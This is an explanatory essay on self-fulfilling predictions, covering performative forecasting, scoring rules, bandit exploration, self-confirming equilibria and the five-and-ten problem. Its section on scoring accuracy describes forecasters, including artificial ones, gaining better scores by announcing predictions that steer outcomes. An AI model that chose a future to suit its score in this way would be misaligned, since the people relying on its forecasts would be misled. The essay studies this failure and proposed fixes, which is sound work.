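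In the simplest case, the chance of rain is 0.3 whatever she believes, so f is flat, 0.3 is the only accurate belief, and ordinary evidence will lead her towards it. A contrary person's curve slopes down. Suppose that Oldenquist's Jones faces his difficulty with probability f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p. If he is sure either way, he will probably do the opposite, but a belief of 0.5 is accurate because f(0.5) = 0.5.

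Economists once disagreed about whether that middle answer exists. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, recounts that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public economic forecasts are generally impossible because people react to them. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that an accurate forecast can still exist. This is easy to see for a single probability, because an unbroken curve from p = 0 to p = 1 can't start below the line f(p) = p or finish above it, so it must meet the line somewhere.

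If the curve has a break, it may jump over the line. Farina and Perdomo repeat an example from 2020 in which the event is certain if the forecast is one half or less and impossible if the forecast is higher. No forecast is accurate, and a forecaster who keeps correcting herself will announce 0, 1, 0, 1 without end. Perdomo shows that randomising solves the problem in a sense. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each morning to choose between announcing 0.50 and 0.51. The event happens on half the mornings, which agrees well with her average forecast. But sorting the mornings by exact forecast shows that the event happens every time she says 0.50 and never when she says 0.51. Perdomo's worked guarantees cover checks that vary smoothly with the forecast, which can't distinguish 0.50 from 0.51.

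### Why scoring accuracy does not help

If several beliefs are accurate, perhaps the woman should choose the most accurate one. Forecasters measure accuracy with scoring rules. A rule is proper if a forecaster who can't influence the outcome expects her best score when she reports what she believes. Squared error is a standard example of a proper rule. If she forecasts a probability of 0.8, her error is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

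At a fixed point p, the event happens with probability p, so the expected squared error is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). This is 0.125 at both p = 0.146 and p = 0.854. Squared error rules out the middle belief, where it is 0.25, but gives no reason to choose between getting up and staying.

Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose forecast of a bank run affects whether savers withdraw their money. Their response function, which gives the probability of a run for each published forecast, has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so any of these forecasts would match the actual probability once published. The expected squared error is 0.09 for both the 10 per cent and the 90 per cent forecast, so accuracy gives the newspaper no reason to prefer the one that makes a run unlikely.

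When the errors do differ, they differ for the wrong reason. Suppose that the woman's stable beliefs are 0.02 and 0.9, because someone who expects to stay in a warm bed nearly always does, while someone who expects to get up sometimes fails. The expected errors are about 0.02 and 0.09. Accuracy now favours staying, and it would favour staying on the morning of her own wedding. Squared error measures how predictable an act is, which has nothing to do with whether it is worth doing. (Critics of active inference make a similar complaint, that a mind which only wanted to avoid surprise would sit in a dark room.)

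Another proper scoring rule would not give a better reason to choose. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, among fixed points for a yes-or-no event, the one that scores best under any such rule has either the highest probability or the lowest. A lopsided rule can break the tie between 0.146 and 0.854, but only because somebody chose a rule that favours one side. For example, the stakes in one of their rules grow exponentially with the probability of whichever outcome is listed first, and their formula implies that the fixed point giving that outcome the highest probability scores best. The rule therefore favours getting up if she lists "get up" before "stay", and staying if she reverses the list.

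A forecaster who cares only about her score faces a further temptation. Suppose the woman announces her forecast to her flatmate, who rewards her for a low squared error, and the announcement itself influences what she does. The table uses the same S-shaped curve as before.

| Forecast she announces | Chance that she then gets up | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.032 | 0.102 | 0.097 |
| 0.146 | 0.146 | 0.125 |
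| 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.125 |
| 0.968 | 0.898 | 0.097 |

She gets the best expected score by exaggerating. Announcing 0.032 is inaccurate, but it makes her so much more likely to stay that the gain in predictability outweighs the error. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about the response function, a forecast strictly between 0 and 1 that earns the best expected score is almost never a fixed point. In their simulation of 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast missed the resulting probabilities by an average distance of 0.1. With two outcomes, a specially designed scoring rule can make the miss arbitrarily small, but with three or more, no proper scoring rule can do this for every response function. In the woman's case, 0.032 and 0.968 score equally well, so exaggerating still leaves her with two equally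 good forecasts.

Perdomo proves that a forecast can pass every test of calibration and still have the worst expected error available. In the middle row, for example, the forecast of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but no forecast on this curve has a higher expected error.

Changing what the forecaster optimises can remove the incentive to exaggerate. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest treating the present chance of the event as fixed, choosing the best forecast for it, letting the chance respond, and repeating. The woman's forecast moved from 0.7 to 0.854 in this way. Under suitable conditions the process leads to a fixed point, and which one it reaches depends on where it starts. Oesterheld and colleagues see the method as an advantage for artificial forecasters, since a system trained this way would not be choosing a future to suit its score. But for a person who wants to know whether to get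 up, the answer would depend on the forecast she happened to have when she woke.

### Counting one's own acts as evidence

A person rarely knows her own response function, but she can keep a record of what she does. Suppose the woman starts with no idea how likely she is to get up, and each morning estimates the chance from her record so far. She begins the record with two imaginary mornings, one when she got up and one when she stayed in bed, so her first estimate is 1/2. Suppose also that her actual chance of getting up always equals her estimate. If she gets up on the first morning, her estimate rises to 2/3, and so does her chance of getting up on the second. If she gets up again, both rise to 3/4.

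Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. Each red draw makes another red draw more likely. The woman's response function is f(p) = p, so every belief from 0 to 1 is a fixed point, meaning that it would be accurate if she held it.

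Her estimate converges with probability 1, and by the hundredth morning, one more act changes it by less than a percentage point. But before the first morning, every limit between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the first few mornings largely determine which one it approaches. She has a 1 in 4 chance of getting up on all of the first three mornings. If she does, the chance that her estimate ends up above one half is already 15 in 16. Of two women who begin exactly alike, one may come to get up on nine mornings in ten and the other on two in ten, and each will have strong statistical evidence for her view of herself.

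Those statistics don't show where the pattern came from. Another woman might have had a fixed tendency to get up since birth, with every value of that tendency equally likely beforehand. Her mornings would reveal a tendency she already had, rather than create one as the first woman's do. Any given sequence of mornings has exactly the same probability in both cases, so no analysis of the sequence can tell which case produced it. Somebody would have to intervene, for instance by dragging the woman out of bed every day for a month. The forced mornings would raise the first woman's later rate of getting up if she counted them, but not the second woman's.

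The same record-keeping could lead to any value when f(p) = p. With the S-shaped curve, it would lead to either 0.146 or 0.854, but early luck would still help determine which.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) argues that it is often a mistake to count one's own acts as evidence. The paper concerns artificial systems, such as language models, that learn to predict sequences and then act by producing whatever they predict. In its opening example, an imaginary fast-food assistant states that cheeseburgers are on the menu and then treats its own statement as evidence about the menu.

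The simplest case from Ortega and colleagues has two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so anyone who watches the expert open box 1 can infer that the prize is there. Now suppose an agent has learned this pattern but has to choose without knowing where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random. If it treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, it concludes that the prize must be in box 1 and expects to win for certain. It would have been just as certain about box 2 if it had picked that one. Its true chance of winning is one half either way. They call this mistake a self-delusion.

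They correct this by treating the agent's own act as an intervention, on the principle that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects". The expert's choice carried information about the prize's location because that location caused the choice. Nothing about the prize caused the agent's choice, so the agent should ignore that choice when it updates its belief about the prize, but should still count what it finds when it opens the box.

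They also tried a harder case with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert is imperfect, and plays the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. An agent that treats its own plays as if they were the expert's can hardly learn from failure. When it plays machine 3, it takes the play as evidence that machine 3 is the best, with a likelihood ratio of 6 over any other machine. If the machine then pays nothing, the likelihood ratio for the loss is only 1/3. The two multiply to 2, so a losing play makes the agent more confident in the machine. In one of three runs of twenty rounds, the agent played the same wrong machine nineteen times, never tried the best one, and won only five times. In another run it also settled mainly on a wrong machine, and in the third it found the right one. When the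 agent treated its plays as interventions, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs. Three runs can only illustrate the problem, but the likelihood ratios explain why it occurs.

The correction removes a bad reason for favouring one of the woman's self-predictions but does not supply a good one, so the predictions remain tied. If she treats getting up as an intervention, she no longer takes it as evidence of an earlier fact, such as that she has always been an early riser or that the day is worth getting up for. She can still learn how cold the floor is, but her actions no longer change her estimate of what she will do tomorrow, so an estimate that began at one half stays there.

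Under the correction, she can still expect to do what she has decided to do. Ortega and colleagues point out that what an agent can infer from her own choice depends on the direction of causation. If choosing a box caused the prize to be in it, the agent would be right to expect the prize after choosing. A self-fulfilling prediction is similar, because the prediction causes the act. The mistake is to treat the act as evidence for whatever would have made it the right one.

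More recent work has found that delusion can survive the correction. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent whose every act is an intervention and who revises her beliefs about causes according to what follows. She can still remain deluded permanently, if the evidence that her own acts produce fits her false beliefs perfectly. (That is a failure to test beliefs about consequences, which a different choice of action could put right.)

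Perdomo's 2025 paper and its 2026 successor study whether a learner will settle down when its predictions shape its data. Farina and Perdomo consider methods with no regret, whose average error is eventually no higher than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. They prove that a random mixture of all the models such a method has produced becomes stable, however people respond to the predictions. A mixture is stable if no other model would have had a lower error on the data that the mixture produced. The woman who keeps count meets a standard of this kind at whatever limit she reaches, so a guarantee that a learner will settle does not guarantee that the evidence determined where.

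### What an informed observer knows

Her flatmate knows that she has stayed in bed on nine of the last ten mornings, so he may object that the rival predictions are not tied. She can consult that record as easily as he can. Someone with a scan of her brain might predict her behavior even more accurately.

He is right that she will probably stay in bed, and anyone whose bet won't affect what she does should bet on it. But the record shows what she does given the beliefs she usually forms. On the S-shaped curve, if she settles on 0.146 every morning, she gets up about once or twice in ten mornings, so her record of one in ten is roughly what the lower fixed point would produce. The record contains no mornings on which she believed 0.854, so it can't show what she would have done if she had.

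Her habits put the odds of staying in bed at 9 to 1, and what she sees from the pillow doesn't change them. The flatmate can accept those odds as his prediction as long as he keeps it to himself. She can't, because the odds partly reflect which belief she will form, and she is forming it now. If she reads the record, concludes that she will stay, and stays because of it, tomorrow's record will show ten mornings out of eleven, and today's record will have been a good guide partly because she followed it.

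Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, explains the difference between the two positions with a device that, like Oldenquist's machine, does the opposite of whatever prediction it is given. An onlooker can foresee what the device will do, but the person who must supply the prediction can't, however much she knows about the past, because her prediction helps cause what it does. The prediction screens off the earlier causes that work through it, which means that once we know the prediction, learning about those causes doesn't change the probability of the outcome.

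The device undermines predictions, but Ismael notes that a question can also make any answer true. If someone asks a computer what answer it is about to display, whatever it displays will be correct. Ismael compares this to a person asking herself what she will decide. She can't get the answer wrong, even though other people may find the question hard.

The flatmate's objection has some force, because screening off applies only to causes that work through the prediction. A habit may keep the woman in bed without affecting what she expects, and Ismael admits that her own decisions about when to wake up are less effective than her decisions to raise a hand, because her will sometimes fails. Suppose the woman has also recorded her expectations, and finds that she stayed in bed on eighteen of the twenty mornings when she was confident of getting up. That would be good evidence that f is nearly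 flat. Only one prediction would then be accurate, and she could learn which from the record. If she had instead usually done what she expected, whether that was getting up or staying in bed, she would learn that either prediction would probably come true, but not which one to adopt.

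## Which ties can be broken by trying things out?

The woman in bed can wonder both what she is about to do and what getting up or staying would lead to. She may not know whether the kitchen would be freezing at six, or whether she would enjoy the quiet or be asleep at her desk by three. She can find out about these consequences by trying, and getting up early once will teach her more about early mornings than a year of lying in.

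She can also experiment on what she will do, for example by tossing a coin each morning to decide which of the two to expect. Because the coin toss would set her expectation independently of her usual reasons, the results would show more reliably than a record of her ordinary expectations whether what she expects affects what she does. But if it does, she would learn only that either prediction would come true if she made it, and she would still have to pick one.

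The two questions are easy to confuse because what people do determines what they find out. A woman who always expects to stay in bed, and always does, gathers no evidence about early mornings. Her low opinion of them may be why she keeps expecting to stay in bed.

### An option that nobody tries

Suppose she knows that staying in bed (option A) is worth 0.5 on some scale of enjoyment. She has never tried getting up (option B). B is worth the same every morning, but she doesn't know how much. She thinks there is a 0.8 probability that it's worth 0.3 and a 0.2 probability that it's worth 0.8, so its expected value is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.4.

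A short-sighted agent, which compares only the next payoffs, takes A because 0.5 is more than 0.4. It predicts that it will take A and get 0.5, and it is right about both. It learns nothing new, so it does the same the next morning. Its predictions never fail, but there is a 20 per cent chance that it is giving up 0.3 every morning for the rest of its life.

Trying B once lowers the expected payoff that morning by 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.4. If one trial reveals what B is worth, there is a 0.2 chance that the agent can switch and gain 0.3 on every later morning, an average gain of 0.06 a morning. It takes two later mornings for the expected gain to exceed the initial loss.

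| Mornings left | Total if she always stays | Expected total if she gets up on the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.52 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 5.44 |
| 100 | 50.00 | 55.84 |

However many mornings are left, she will never try B if she is too impatient. If she values each morning at only 0.6 of the one before, all the later gains together are worth 0.09 today, which is not enough. She would need to value tomorrow at more than 0.625 of today to try B. The trial also has to be informative. If B's value changed at random every morning, she would learn nothing from one trial about the next, and she would be right to stay in bed.

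Slivkins, Xu and Zuo study this trap in general in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025). In a bandit problem, someone repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the payoff of the option picked. A greedy learner fits the best model it can to the payoffs so far and picks the best option under that model, without ever exploring on purpose. Slivkins and colleagues call a model a decoy if the option it ranks highest is not the best one, but the model is correct about that option's payoff. Suppose B's true payoff is 0.8. The model that puts B's payoff at 0.3 is then a decoy, because it ranks A highest and is right that A's payoff is 0.5.

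They prove that when a greedy learner is choosing among finitely many models, its average loss per round shrinks to zero if there is no decoy. If there is one, and the learner starts with a single noisy sample of each option, it has some chance of forever choosing the option that is best according to the decoy. The proof shows only that this chance is above zero, so it may be very small. But in several standard families of problems, almost every case has a decoy.

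Background knowledge can break a tie. If the woman knew that the two options were worth 1.3 together, she could infer from the 0.5 she gets in bed that getting up is worth 0.8. Variety can help too. Slivkins and colleagues find that greedy learners can succeed when circumstances differ enough from round to round and payoffs depend on them in a simple way. If the woman gets up on bright mornings because those look worth it, she learns something about getting up that she can apply to grey mornings.

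### Wrong models that fit everything seen

Economists call a similar situation, in which the unknown is how other people would react, a self-confirming equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines it as one in which each player does what is best given her beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens along the path the game takes. They may be wrong about what would happen off that path. Suppose the woman would like to make coffee at six but believes that the noise would infuriate her flatmate. She stays in bed, he sleeps, and everything she sees agrees with her belief, although in fact he wouldn't mind. In a Nash equilibrium, the more familiar idea, her belief about his reaction would also have to be correct.

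Fudenberg and Levine later called such beliefs "superstitions" in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (2009). They argue that a false belief about untried behaviour also underlies the Lucas critique, the warning that a relationship economists have measured under one policy may not hold under another. How much harm superstitions can do depends on when they change the outcome. The 1993 paper stated a theorem that, under certain conditions on the players' beliefs, a self-confirming equilibrium has the same outcome as some Nash equilibrium. Kamada disproved it with a counterexample in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (2010).

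Control theorists had found the single-agent version earlier. In *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, Borkar and Varaiya (1979) consider a system that moves randomly between states, with probabilities that depend on what a controller does. The controller has a finite list of models of how the system might work and, for each model, a rule for how to act if that model is correct. At every step it picks the model with the highest likelihood given everything so far and follows that model's rule. Borkar and Varaiya prove that the controller settles on one model, and that this model gives the right probabilities for what happens while the controller follows its rule.

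The model can still be wrong about every action that the rule never recommends. Mete, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that exploration stops as the estimate settles, so the controller learns only how the system behaves under the few actions it still takes. They also recount a 1974 result by Petr Mandl, who showed that the controller finds the true model if any two models on the list disagree about every action in every state, because every action then tests every model. The woman's two models of early mornings don't meet this condition. They make the same prediction about staying in bed, so their likelihoods stay equal for as long as she stays there.

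The two models are therefore tied, but the tie concerns what getting up is like, and she can break it by getting up.

### Favouring the models that promise more

In 1982 P. R. Kumar and A. Becker noticed that the controller's mistakes all lean the same way. Their argument needs a little notation. Let J(θ, π) be the average reward that a way of acting π would earn in the long run if the model θ were true, and let J*(θ) be the highest average that any way of acting could earn under θ. Write p for the truth. Suppose the controller has settled on a model θ* and acts in the way π* that is best under it. Then

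J*(θ*) = J(θ*, π*) = J(p, π*) ≤ J*(p).

The first step holds because π* is the best way of acting if θ* is true. The second holds because θ* is correct about everything that happens under π*, as Borkar and Varaiya proved. The last holds because no way of acting can earn more than the best one. So the model the controller ends up with can underestimate, but not overestimate, how much the controller could earn. If getting up is really worth 0.8 and the woman has settled on the model in which it is worth 0.3, the line becomes 0.5 = 0.5 = 0.5 ≤ 0.8.

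If she wrongly believes that early mornings are wonderful, she gets up, finds out they aren't, and changes her mind. But if she wrongly believes they are miserable, she stays in bed and never discovers the mistake.

Kumar and Becker's remedy was to favor models that predict higher rewards. *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2020) describes their controller as adding a bonus α(t)J*(θ) to the logarithm of each model's likelihood after t rounds, where J*(θ) is the best long-run average reward possible if model θ is true. The controller then picks the model with the highest total. The weight α(t) must grow without limit so that the bonus eventually outweighs any small advantage in likelihood that a model with a lower J* gained by luck. But it must grow more slowly than t, because a model that keeps making wrong predictions about what the controller is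 actually doing falls behind in proportion to t, and the bonus must not make up for that. Under these conditions, the model that the controller settles on has a J* at least as high as the true model's. By the earlier argument it can't be higher, so the controller ends up earning the best possible long-run average.

This takes little exploring. Suppose each payoff is 0 or 1, and A yields 1 on half of all mornings. B yields 1 on 80 per cent of mornings according to the hopeful model and on 30 per cent according to the gloomy one, and the gloomy model is right. Let α(t) = ln t. The hopeful model then has a bonus of 0.3 × ln t over the gloomy one, because it predicts an average payoff of 0.8 and the gloomy model predicts 0.5. Each morning on which she tries B lowers the hopeful model's log-likelihood, relative to its rival's, by about 0.58 on average. So she tries B until the losses outweigh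 the bonus, then stays in bed until the bonus has caught up, and tries again. She gets up early roughly three times in the first hundred mornings, five in the first ten thousand and eight in the first million. If B had yielded 1 on 80 per cent of mornings, the same trials would have favoured the hopeful model, and she would have gone on getting up.

Mete, Singh and colleagues, including Kumar, prove that for a version of this method the total reward lost through learning grows only with the logarithm of time. In *Optimistic World Models*, Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to agents that learn a model of a video game and practise inside it. They argue that such an agent resembles the controller of 1979, because it fits a model to its own experience and then acts as if that model were correct. On a standard set of Atari games, adding a bias towards rewarding outcomes raised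 one agent's average score from 97 to 153 per cent of a human player's. But on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game notorious for needing exploration, the biased agent scored the same as the original.

Kumar and Becker wrote about control, not self-prediction, but their method resembles Byrnes's suggestion that reward determines the choice between self-predictions when evidence can't. In both, several models remain plausible given their likelihoods, and the choice between them depends on the promised benefit. The comparison is limited because the controller can learn from acting on a hopeful model whether that model was right, which makes its hopefulness reasonable. When the woman acts on the prediction that she is about to get up, she can only confirm it. If she favours that prediction because she thinks the morning will be lovely, getting up tests whether the morning is lovely.

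### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can also reject a good option through reasoning alone. LessWrong's *5 and 10* gives an informal example, in which someone who cares only about money chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. They might reason that if they take the five, it must be worth more than the ten, because they always take whatever is worth more. They would then conclude that they should take the five.

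Demski and Garrabrant (2019) show in *Embedded Agency* that a carefully written program may not notice that something is wrong, though a person would. Their agent knows its own code and the code of its surroundings, which pay out whatever amount it takes. It spends a long time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take five I get x, and if I take ten I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes five. Otherwise it takes ten. If it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the five, although one would expect it to find none and take the ten.

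The explanation depends on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P is provable". In symbols, the theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P.

If we can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then we can prove P. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes five it gets five, and if it takes ten it gets nothing".

1. Suppose that P is provable. The agent's search will find the proof. Five is more than nothing, so the agent takes five.
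2. It gets five, so the first half of P is true. The second half is true as well, because in logic a sentence "if X, then Y" counts as true whenever X is false, and the agent does not take ten.
3. So if P is provable, P is true, or □P → P. The agent can prove this itself, since it only has to follow its own code.
4. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
5. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

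The theorem behind the fourth step has a short proof. It uses a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, then P", or Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → P). Logicians can construct sentences that refer to themselves like this, and *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) gives a similar one in English: "If this sentence is verified, then the agents will cooperate." Suppose that Ψ is provable. Then one can prove the equivalent statement, that □Ψ implies P. One can also prove □Ψ, because a proof can be checked step by step. Together these give a proof of P. So □Ψ implies □P, and since we are given that □P implies P, □Ψ implies P. This is equivalent to Ψ, so we have proved Ψ. Therefore □Ψ holds, and so does P.

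The agent's proof is a self-fulfilling prediction because finding it causes the act that makes it true. The proof is valid, so a better proof checker would not reject it. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, a forum post about agents that follow whatever policy would have seemed best in advance, adds that such a proof can be shorter than a non-spurious one, which has to establish what would happen after taking the ten. That may require a long calculation, which the spurious proof can skip. An agent that looks at short proofs first may therefore find the spurious one first.

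The effect also doesn't depend on unlimited time to search. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses Andrew Critch's 2019 version of Löb's theorem, which covers proofs of limited length. In its example, a program cooperates with another program if it can find a short enough proof that the other will cooperate. The self-fulfilling proof has a good result here, because two copies of the program cooperate even though each seems to be waiting for the other. A proof that they cooperate would make its own conclusion true, so by Löb's theorem there is one, and both copies find it.

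These agents are in one respect better off than the woman in bed. She can know, of each of her two predictions, that believing it would make it true. But a consistent proof system can't prove, of each of two incompatible sentences, that the sentence is true if it is provable, because by Löb's theorem the system would then prove both. Some feature of the program, such as the order of the search, has already determined which sentence gets proved.

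### Why the mistake survives

The agent's conclusion about the ten is never refuted, because the agent never takes the ten. Using probabilities instead of proofs doesn't solve this. To work out what to expect from taking the ten, the agent would divide the probability of taking it and getting a given sum by the probability of taking it. If the agent is certain it won't take the ten, both probabilities are zero and the result is undefined.

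*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a subtler failure. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running an imaginary market in which traders bet on them. Suppose one very rich trader bets that the agent will get nothing if it takes the ten. The bet keeps the agent from taking the ten, and because the bet is void unless the agent takes it, the trader loses no money and can bet the same way next time.

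It is also not enough for the agent to be slightly unsure what it will do. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent almost always turns left, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly because its circuits would be damaged if it did. In the same way, a woman who gets up at six only when the fire alarm goes off will expect getting up at six to be unpleasant.

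The five-and-ten problem arises from an agent's knowledge of its own action, but the mistake it produces is about consequences. Taking the ten once, in ordinary circumstances, would correct that mistake, so this is one of the ties that experiment can break.

### What exploring costs

The simplest remedy is to force the agent to explore. Under epsilon-exploration, it takes each action at random with some small probability ε. According to *Two Major Obstacles*, the market-based agent then learns to take the ten except when it explores. The counterpart for an agent that relies on proofs is the "chicken rule", which *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* states as taking the ten if the agent proves that it will take the five. The rule would make the conclusion of any such proof false, and the spurious argument depends on that conclusion.

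Demski and Garrabrant stress that the agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore. If it could, it might treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing from them about what happens when it isn't exploring.

Random exploration is wasteful. In the example of A and B, an agent that gets up at random on one morning in a hundred will wait a hundred mornings on average for a trial whose gains would have made up for its losses by the third morning. If B turns out to be worth 0.3, the agent will keep trying it one morning in a hundred and lose 0.2 each time.

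Trying things out can also be dangerous. If one exploratory act in a thousand is fatal, somebody who explores once a day has less than a 3 per cent chance of surviving ten years. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a more general result about agents that are sure to end up acting as well as possible in any environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent can never stop exploring, since some untried course of action might always turn out to be better. As a result, any event one can describe, including the agent's own destruction, will either happen or become permanently out of its reach. The proof assumes that the environment offers no way of getting nearly perfect rewards for ever.

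The result depends on how much the agent must learn. An agent that only has to tell two possibilities apart, like the woman with her early mornings, can try once and stop. For agents that know less, Cohen and colleagues propose leaving the exploring to a mentor. Their agent hands over control when it expects to learn a lot from what the mentor does, and does so less often over time. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor. Relying on a mentor protects the agent only to the extent that the mentor knows what is dangerous. The woman could similarly ask a friend who gets up at six what it is like.

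An act done at random may also have different consequences from the same act done on purpose. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its code and wants somebody who would not steal. A theft that happens by chance might go unforeseen and unpunished, so exploring would teach the agent that stealing is worthwhile. But if the agent concluded that it should steal as a policy, the interviewer would see this and turn it down. *Two Major Obstacles* describes a case where the agent gets a reward for taking the ten, but a much larger one if a predictor expected it to take the five. The predictor can't foresee the random choices, so in those trials the ten always looks better. The agent learns to take it and misses the larger reward.

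Self-predictions face the same difficulty, because a random act is by design one that the agent did not predict. If half the pleasure of getting up early comes from having looked forward to it, the woman will experience only the other half when she gets up because of a coin flip. She will learn most about getting up on purpose by doing it on purpose, and to do that she must first come to expect that she will.

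An agent can also explore more selectively. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) treat a hypothesis as a recommended action together with a predicted reward. Their agent must not keep overestimating its own rewards. If a hypothesis keeps predicting more than the agent expects to get, the agent may reject it only because of a bad record, so the agent has to keep testing it. "Get up, and it will be worth 0.8" predicts more than the 0.5 she gets in bed, so she has to try it. If getting up is really worth 0.3, each trial adds a shortfall of 0.5 to the hypothesis's record. She can ignore "Get up, and it will be worth 0.3" because it predicts less than she already gets. An agent of this kind would not stay stuck on the five dollars, because "take the ten and get ten" predicts a higher reward and proves correct when tested.

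Even so, these agents can end up behaving differently from one another. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer prove that when two such agents play a game against each other repeatedly, they can settle on any of a wide range of outcomes, provided that each gets at least what it could have secured for itself. One pair may come to cooperate while another does not, though both have tested the alternatives thoroughly, because what each agent finds depends on how the other has come to behave. Similarly, the woman may find from her experiments that a morning in bed and a morning up are both worth 0.5. She will then know everything about the consequences, but whichever she expects to do tomorrow, she will still be right.

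## Can reward break the tie without distorting beliefs about the world?

Byrnes proposes that the woman's brain breaks the tie by favouring whichever plan predicts more reward. But he also holds that the brain makes plans out of the same kind of model that it uses for the weather or the contents of a wallet. If the brain favoured any such model for predicting more reward, people ought to believe whatever they would like to be true, and mostly they don't.

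### How a model wins

In Byrnes's 2019 version, the brain's many models compete for what he calls prominence. A model gains prominence if it correctly predicts sensations, if it correctly predicts signals from inside the body such as hunger and tiredness, if it fits models that are already prominent, and if it predicts a large reward. The most prominent model determines both what the person believes and what she does.

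Suppose it is seven on a Tuesday morning and the woman's brain has produced five models. In the first, she is lying on a beach, which doesn't fit the grey light or the blanket. In the second, she has slept enough, but her limbs feel heavier than that model predicts. In the third, it is Sunday, which fits the light and her heavy limbs but not her memory of going to work yesterday. In the remaining two, she is getting up or staying in bed, and both models predict the light, the blanket, the tiredness and Tuesday. The getting-up model also predicts coffee and an unhurried journey to work, while the staying-in-bed model predicts warmth. If the coffee and the journey are expected to be more rewarding, her brain selects the getting-up model, and she believes that she is getting up and then does so.

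The brain also learns what is worth wanting from the bodily signals. If she thinks coffee cures this kind of headache, she expects hers to fade after a cup, and the idea becomes more or less prominent each time she drinks one, depending on whether it does. Once she has learned it, any plan that includes coffee immediately gets credit, without her having to imagine the whole morning. The amount of credit depends on her present state. Byrnes points out that the prospect of feeling cold can count for or against a plan, depending on how warm one already is.

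Fit with accepted models serves as a Bayesian prior, though Byrnes doubts that the brain literally calculates with Bayes' rule. He thinks models can be combined, so someone who has never seen a rubber wine glass can imagine one from what she knows about rubber and glasses. A new model fits if it changes an accepted one in only one or two places, or if it doesn't contradict the accepted models where they are precise and confident.

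### Why people don't see money in empty wallets

Byrnes raised the worry about wishful thinking himself, with the example of a surprise gift in an unmarked box. If reward helps determine which models win, a hungry person should expect to find food in the box, and someone in a noisy room should expect earplugs. In 2019, Byrnes kept the idea that the brain uses the same machinery to model the world and choose actions, but supposed that the first three tests are strict enough to nearly always leave only one model of the outside world. Reward would then have little effect on beliefs about the world. The tests would still often leave several possible plans, and reward could determine which one wins.

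Byrnes gives no formula, but a scoring rule can illustrate this more exactly. Suppose each model's score is the natural logarithm of its prior, plus the logarithm of its likelihood, plus a bonus for the reward it predicts. If the woman's two plans are equal on the first two terms, and getting up has a bonus 0.5 higher than staying, getting up wins. Now suppose she opens her wallet and finds it empty. A model in which the wallet is full of banknotes gave that sight a probability of one in a million, which lowers its score by 13.8, so an extra 0.5 for the pleasure of being rich makes no difference.

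Under this rule, however, she would still believe in the imaginary banknotes if the bonus for them rose above 13.8. Byrnes warned that the brain can't just be adding up points, because people would then spend all day checking their wallets. Some of the tests must be able to rule out a model however much reward it predicts.

His claim that observers rarely if ever face ties is less convincing, since a face-down card and a tossed coin are both ties. But an observer who faces a tie can remain uncertain. The woman can believe that heads and tails are equally likely until the coin lands, and that belief fits everything she knows about it. She can't leave getting up undecided in the same way, because waiting means staying in bed. Being able to leave the question open may keep her wishes from distorting her beliefs about the coin, even if such ties are common.

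### Where evidence never decides

Byrnes applied his wider condition (incompatible models that evidence never separates) to two further cases besides plans.

Someone walking in a forest could use the walk to build a better model of trees, of clouds or of rocks, or could learn nothing. Each model would improve some predictions, so accuracy alone gives no reason to study one thing rather than another. Reward does give a reason, since someone who lives on fruit needs to know about trees. The options aren't strictly exclusive, because a person can learn about both trees and clouds, but attention during the walk is limited. Reward affects what the walker learns, but it need not make any of the resulting beliefs false.

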